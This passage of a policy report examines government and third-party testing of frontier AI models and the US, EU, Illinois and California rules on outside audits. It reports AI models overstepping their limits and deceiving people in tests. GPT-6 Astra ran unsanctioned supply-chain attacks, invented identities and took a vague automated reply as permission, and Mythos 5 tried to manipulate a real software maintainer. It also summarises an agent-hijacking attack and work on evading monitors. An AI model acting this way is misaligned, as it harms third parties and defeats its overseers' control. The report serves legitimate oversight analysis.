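No law lets either institute demand access to a model or delay its release. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", and the UK has been reluctant to legislate, partly because it fears slowing the industry.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to give the US government early access to their most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the access lasts up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, and that the order creates no licence or clearance requirement. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the usual minimum of 20 in AEF-1, the assessors' own standard.

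The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models it covers, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form".

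Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had already released, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cyber tasks. It called the problem narrow and said the government had sent no detailed written support for its position. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

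The US government can therefore halt a model, even though CAISI can't. A developer that receives a request from CAISI knows that CAISI's parent department has this power, so refusing may feel riskier than the word "voluntary" suggests. But the power isn't tied to any published test or standard. Anthropic could not have known in advance what result would keep its models available, and outsiders had no assessment to check afterwards.

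### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI publishes more about its methods than most government bodies that handle security. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model attempts separate challenges, each of which requires it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

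The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to combine many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before really trying the industrial part.

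AISI doesn't state whether Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards. Nothing stopped the model in the successful runs, but some failures could in principle have been refusals.

In May, AISI reported on a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do better by at least that much nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before. AISI concluded that estimates of what AI can do can change without a developer releasing a new model. This complicates testing before release, because a tester may examine one version while the developer is already finishing a stronger one.

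The same post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates how quickly models can take on longer tasks. In November 2025, AISI thought that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference over a year is large:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year

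Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit, so these tests could no longer measure the full extent of its ability. AISI also warns that it timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

AISI's April post ends with advice for organisations that might be attacked, such as installing security updates promptly. It makes no recommendation to Anthropic and doesn't report that Anthropic changed anything in response. AISI was mainly informing the government and the country's defenders, who need to know what attackers may soon be able to do whether or not a given release was wise.

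### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In a test published on 28 September 2026, AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. AISI had access to the model before its public release and ran the test in a simulation, with the classifiers that block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a software supply chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that others use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

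AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might also feel free to go ahead after such a vague answer, so some of the 29.2% may reflect the setup of the test. But the vague reply doesn't explain the attacks that continued after AISI clarified the limits.

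AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This would not necessarily have improved its behavior, because a model that thinks the victims are imaginary might see no harm in attacking them. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before these results became public. It announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The measures OpenAI describes in *Path to Astra* cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, so they address the kind of behaviour AISI found. But OpenAI attributes the Critical rating to its own investigation, and it is unclear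 whether AISI's results affected the rating, the protections or the release date.

On 1 December, AISI published a harder capability test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with safeguards disabled, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

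| Published in 2026 | Model | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Not stated | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Cyber classifiers off | Completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs |
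| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Off | Took over Zero Energy in every completed run |

Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

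### Capability and behaviour, without a verdict on risk

These tests show what a model can do and, in the September case, what it tends to do, but none combines the findings into an overall judgement of risk. In the invented example of the 80% filter, AISI's tests with the classifiers off could provide the odds of success with the model's help, but the company would still supply the 80% figure.

In other work on safeguards, AISI has looked for ways to break the filters on commercial models, and in July it described attacks by its own staff on the systems companies use to monitor their internal agents. Such work could supply some of the missing figures. But these four published tests contain no finding on whether a release was acceptable or whether Anthropic or OpenAI had followed its own policy. OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold and that its new safeguards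 were sufficient.

AISI has a good reason for not declaring models safe. Companies would quote such a declaration, and the public might blame the government for any later disaster. AISI has no legal powers, so it would be taking responsibility for decisions it can't control.

### What a state can contribute

Taxpayers fund AISI, so a developer can't cut off its income after a harsh finding. The developer could still withdraw access, but it would have to explain this to a government.

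A state tester can also use secret information. A private assessor has to guess which steps of an attack are hardest for real criminals or hostile states, while intelligence agencies may know. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design of Zero Energy, and the American order puts the NSA in charge of classified benchmarks. Staff with security clearance can work on weapons questions that would be dangerous to discuss with a private firm. OpenAI lists national security expertise among what governments bring to the partnership.

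Governments can act on the results as well. The press release for AISI's first report on AI trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the aim is to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". It quotes Jade Leung, who is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

State testers can also cause harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in AISI's cyber tests reached the live internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, some directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate a software maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting damage. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) names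 GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an investigation of its causes, but companies can reasonably ask how securely a government will handle their models.

### Releases before a government test

By the spring of 2024, many companies had reportedly not shared their most advanced models with the institutes before release. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. That was a fair reason to wait, since two incompatible sets of tests would have doubled the work, but it became weaker after the institutes tested models jointly that November.

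In July 2025 CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but attacked the system only after release. It found two new vulnerabilities. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about 50% of the time. CAISI had at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, so a short test before release might have missed the danger. OpenAI described the exercise as "a preliminary step into a new domain" and presents it as an example of government testing that made a product more secure.

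xAI released Grok 4 ten months before it signed its agreement with CAISI. That doesn't prove that no government tester saw the model first, because testers don't publish everything. In AISI's list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026, no title or summary names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. AISI may have tested such models privately or not at all, and the public can't tell which. The NSA's classified benchmarks will make this worse, since even a company that did well on them might be unable to publish the details.

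Government testers don't need the developer's permission to assess open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, even if testing reveals serious risks.

### Political direction

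When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. CAISI's earlier agreements with developers were later renegotiated to fit his directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the institute's officials to the White House. That month Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", created a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The staff of a small institute could reasonably wonder how the White House would receive an alarming test result, though none of this shows that anyone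 altered results.

In July 2026 the British government abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute into a new office under the prime minister. Its findings now have a shorter route to the people who can act on them, but a prime minister could also redirect its work more easily.

American officials have judged companies on grounds that have little to do with testing. On 1 September 2026, Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic remained a "supply chain risk" for defence. The Pentagon had applied that label in March, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

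## Laws that require outside assessment: the European Union, Illinois and California

The British and American institutes can't force developers to hand over a model, but lawmakers have begun to give private assessors a role. The European Union expects developers of the most capable models to have outsiders test those models, with two exceptions. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. California makes companies disclose how much they involve outsiders and has started to regulate auditors, but it doesn't require any company to hire one.

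| Question | European Union | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty cover? | Companies that signed the Code of Practice, for models with "systemic risk" | Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | No company has to undergo an assessment |
| What do outsiders examine? | The model, through tests | Whether the company complied with the law and with its own policy | Whatever the company asks them to |
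| Who may do it? | Qualified independent evaluators | Competent third parties with no financial interest in the company | From 2029, only registered auditors may check compliance with state law |
| Who chooses and pays? | The company, in practice | The company | The company |
| What does the public see? | Summaries of the company's own reports, in some cases | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | The company's statement of how far it involved outsiders |
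| What can follow a bad result? | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Commission can order changes or impose a fine | The attorney general can sue for a penalty | Nothing specific |

### How the AI Act and its Code fit together

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Systemic risk is roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a company could try to satisfy it with its own staff.

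The expectation that outsiders take part comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance on how to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute presents the Code's Safety and Security chapter as one way to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way, which might not involve outsiders.

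Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

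The Code's standard of "adequate" access is more generous than the "minimum information necessary" that the Frontier Model Forum would give assessors. But the Code gives little guidance on how much access is adequate in a particular case, and the company is the first to interpret the word. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does require signatories to accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, so what counts as adequate should rise as testing improves.

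Under the Code, outside evaluators carry out evaluations, and the company judges the overall risk. In the invented example of the filters, an evaluator might find that the filters stop 55% of attempts, not the 80% the company had claimed. The company would then combine this result with its own evidence, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A sensible company would take the evaluator's result very seriously, but the evaluator has no power to block the release.

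### Two ways to do without an outsider

A company may skip external evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the Code's process. The company compares the two models' benchmark scores and looks for differences in design, capabilities or safeguards that might raise the risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have tested thoroughly, since a second round of tests would take up scarce experts' time and probably reveal little. A company releasing a clearly more capable model shouldn't qualify.

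The weakness of this exception is that the company makes the comparison. Benchmarks mostly measure capability, and two models with similar scores can behave differently. One might cheat on hard tasks or attack targets outside its instructions far more often than the other. A company that hadn't tested for such behaviour could believe in good faith that the models did not differ in any relevant way, and an outside assessor who might have corrected it would never see the model.

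A company that finds its model similarly safe to another can skip both the external evaluation and the public summary. Signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

The other exception lets a company go ahead without external evaluators if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified one and failed. The Code's example of an early effort is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

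Some exception like this is necessary because a company may be unable to find a qualified assessor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are few. But the terms a company offers affect how many assessors apply. If it offers very little time and insists on approving every publication, a good evaluator may decline, and the company can then report that its search failed. The exception would work better if a company could use it only after offering terms that met a published minimum, such as those in AEF-1, the assessors' own standard.

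A company could apparently also combine the two exceptions. Suppose it fails to find an evaluator for model A, completes the rest of the Code's process, and releases the model. It could later argue that model B is similarly safe to model A, and outsiders would have evaluated neither model.

The Commission's AI Office can notice this because signatories send it a report on each model, and a company that used no external evaluators has to explain which exception applied. The public doesn't get the full report, so most people will have to rely on the AI Office to check these explanations carefully.

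### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it never made the Code's commitment to use external evaluators.

The Code is stricter than the signatories' own policies, most of which treat outside tests of models as optional. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 is supposed to explain how the company meets its European duties, yet it uses the word "may" when discussing independent evaluators. The Code's exceptions partly justify that wording, but a reader of the framework might not realise that the Code would require an independent evaluation if a company had a new and more capable model and a qualified evaluator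 were available.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers against a frontier developer.

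The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Commission would probably make inquiries, but the company could still argue that it had met Article 55 by other means. It is unclear how well that argument would work.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, whereas no public authority chooses the assessor under the Illinois or Californian laws. This power is reserved for cases where the company's information is insufficient or there is reason to investigate a serious risk, so it won't replace the ordinary evaluations that companies arrange for themselves.

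### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to the Daily Herald, it passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

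The audit duty applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

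Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor performs "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The section does not require the auditor to estimate how dangerous the company's models are.

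One of the ten subjects is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The law requires the company to describe its approach to this but sets no minimum. A company could apparently use optional wording like that in today's policies, writing that it may consult outsiders when it thinks this would be useful. If it then consulted none, even a competent auditor would have to report that it had complied.

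The law also requires companies to review whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that this review took place and that the right people took part, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

The audit still covers more than compliance with the company's own policy. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should look for those too. Suppose a company announces that its filters stop 80% of attacks, while its internal notes show that the safety team believes the figure is 55%. The company may have followed its framework, but it has probably broken the law, and an auditor who reads the notes can report this. A real auditor would meet harder cases. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly claimed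 that AI had not yet doubled its pace, but expressed less certainty about this in its private report. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and Anthropic would have a decent argument that its claim qualifies.

A later section of the law lets companies comply through an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that the drafters may have expected Illinois auditors to examine the assessment itself. If they did, they should have written that into the audit duty, so that auditors could cite it to a company reluctant to have its reasoning examined.

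### Choosing the Illinois auditor

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The law forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. The state doesn't approve or accredit auditors, and a developer may keep the same one every year.

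These rules would stop a company from hiring a firm in which it owns shares or promising a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", which in ordinary legal use often means ownership. If it means that here, a firm could audit an AI company while selling it a great deal of consulting work, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

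The law requires large developers to pay the state a pro rata share of the cost of administering it. The legislature could have paid auditors from a similar pool, and evidence from other industries gives some reason to consider this, but the law leaves developers to pay their auditors directly.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but the frontier AI industry has few that everyone accepts. Until better standards exist, the first auditors will have a lot of discretion over how thoroughly to investigate, and a reason to be lenient, because they will want the client to hire them again.

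### What the auditor may see

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. This is much more than the single document METR had for its October review at Anthropic. The company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but an auditor who can't take notes on several thousand pages will miss things.

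The Illinois law mentions materials but not interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that logs, test results and even the models count as materials, but it would be harder to argue that a conversation with an engineer does. Even the lowest of the four proposed levels of assurance includes some interviews and lets the auditor send requests to the model, so an audit in Illinois could be good on documents but weaker than that level on everything else.

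The gap matters more because of how the law protects employees. A company may not punish those who handle critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or certain colleagues with power to investigate, but the law doesn't include the auditor in this list. After the dispute at OpenAI over what its researchers had told outside assessors, a cautious employee might see that telling the auditor about a danger could be riskier than reporting it to the attorney general.

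The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and recommend improvements. It must also name the people who conducted the audit, list their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they used. These disclosures resemble those *Audit Cards* recommends, and they at least let readers tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

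### Publication and penalties in Illinois

The company has to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can't suppress a critical audit altogether, which several developers could have done under their earlier contracts with METR. The law requires a report every year, so readers will also know if one is missing.

But the company makes the redactions, and it may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would break another law or endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to object publicly to a redaction, and the company may bind the auditor to confidentiality. METR's newer terms at Anthropic are better in this respect, since METR can say that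 it disagrees.

If the attorney general, who enforces the law, asks for the report, the company must show it, but normally "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit.

A bad audit has no automatic consequence, and neither the auditor nor the state can stop a release because of it. But the attorney general can sue a company that failed to have an audit, made a false statement or broke its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the law.

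The maximum for a first violation is about the lowest price of a serious audit. The proposal of January 2026 put an audit at the second level of assurance at $1 million or more. A company that skipped its audit for three years would face at most:

1 + 3 + 3 = $7 million

Three audits at the second level would cost at least $3 million, which is less than the fines for repeatedly skipping them if the attorney general sued each time and won the maximum. In the first year, though, a company with something to hide could refuse the audit and pay a fine no larger than the cost of the audit. The bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

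For a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty Illinois can impose for a single violation.

Illinois law addresses models that a company never releases more directly than EU law does. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The auditor can check that the company did this. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover a model that only the company's own staff use. If internal agents become the greater danger, as METR's joint assessment of four companies suggests they could, the summaries may be more useful than the audit, even though the company writes them itself.

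### What California requires companies to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main frontier AI law. It was enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026, and was the model for much of the Illinois law. A large developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to report the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess the model.

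A company can satisfy both requirements by writing that it used no outside evaluators. The disclosure still helps readers compare companies and notice when one stops inviting evaluators. It also lets the state penalise a company over its statements about outside evaluators, by up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue a company that firmly promises an outside test in its framework and then omits it, but has nothing to enforce if the framework says only that the company "may" arrange one.

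Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in the California or New York laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups the three laws together because they share most of their definitions, thresholds and structure. A company operating in all three states can therefore prepare much the same documents for each, and its Illinois auditor will in effect check most of what it tells California.

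### SB 813: approved verifiers that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI assessors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the first bill, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical knowledge, and manage their conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads the state, loses its independence or neglects its own cybersecurity.

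An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control, but that condition doesn't clearly cover publication. The contract for METR's October 2026 review allowed Anthropic to veto the report. Under a contract like that, the assessor reaches its conclusions freely, but the company can keep them secret.

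Each approved organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance. This will help people judge the assessors, but the law doesn't require a report on any company they assess.

Under SB 813, no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or release a model. The law offers one modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Companies that fear lawsuits may therefore find an audit worth paying for, and their insurers may insist on one.

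Earlier versions of McNerney's bill were more ambitious. In one, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, private bodies would have certified that developers exercised heightened care, and could have withdrawn certification from a model that didn't meet their requirements. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. The final law has no commission, no certification of models and no stricter standards. Some critics of the earlier plan may be relieved, since private certifiers who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. But the stricter standards would have addressed what a company should have to achieve beyond following its own policy, which the Illinois law leaves open.

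### AB 1405: a register and rules on independence

From 1 January 2029, the second law will require anyone to register with the state before offering, selling or carrying out an audit of whether a company's controls comply with state law. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An audit of whether a developer follows its framework, as SB 53 requires, seems to fall under this law. A broader risk assessment like METR's probably doesn't, because it doesn't test compliance with a statute.

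California's *AB 1405* (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026) has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois law. An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count by itself. It also can't evaluate a system it helped design or operate. Anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit while employed by the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

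Individuals also can't seek or negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. This covers the pending job offer that Bak-Coleman found missing from the AEF-1 checklist. An earlier draft also barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor may start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends. Because the companies pay far more than the assessors, dropping the rule helps keep talented people willing to do audits but makes it harder to keep them strict.

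Accountants licensed in California satisfy many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. Those rules are long established but were written for a different subject, and an accountancy licence is little evidence that someone can judge a biological weapons test of an AI model.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. That is a good rule, because a short audit with poor access can otherwise look much like a thorough one. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

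Together with SB 813, the law prepares for audits that a later law might require. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, California plans to approve auditors but doesn't require developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but has no role in approving who does them. Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, when California's criteria are due but a year before its register takes effect.

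### Earlier audit duties, and the federal alternative

California nearly had compulsory audits sooner. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He objected to the bill as a whole, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed audits. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final law does not. If SB 1047 had become law, Illinois would by now have at least one round of audits to learn from.

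The closest equivalent to an audit requirement at the US federal level is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

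OpenAI counts its November agreements with four assessors towards its commitments under the accord, but they would not satisfy Illinois's SB 315, because none of the four will audit whether OpenAI complied with a legal standard. METR, however, will be able to study a model while OpenAI is still training it, which no Illinois auditor can insist on. OpenAI's voluntary arrangements look deeper than the audit that Illinois will require, but OpenAI can end them, or make the next ones shallower, without breaking any law.

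Congress has not made the promise a legal requirement. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in the autumn of 2026. If Congress passes a law on audits, companies may be able to follow it instead of the Illinois law, but only if its audit and reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. The accord alone is unlikely to qualify, because Illinois can accept a federal document as a substitute only if that document requires the audit.

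## Who chooses and pays the assessor: an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the Illinois law, each AI developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The best evidence on how such an arrangement affects an auditor's honesty comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the western Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

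### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants that could pollute heavily to commission annual audits, because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

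On paper, the system had serious safeguards. The regulator certified the audit teams and reviewed their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and inventing the numbers.

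### The reform

The researchers worked with the regulator to put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
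- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also used the colleges' readings as the true values against which to compare the auditors' readings. Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants audited under the old rules and measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors had. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, but an honest auditor's readings should be higher than the colleges' about as often as they are lower.

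### What happened to the reports and the pollution

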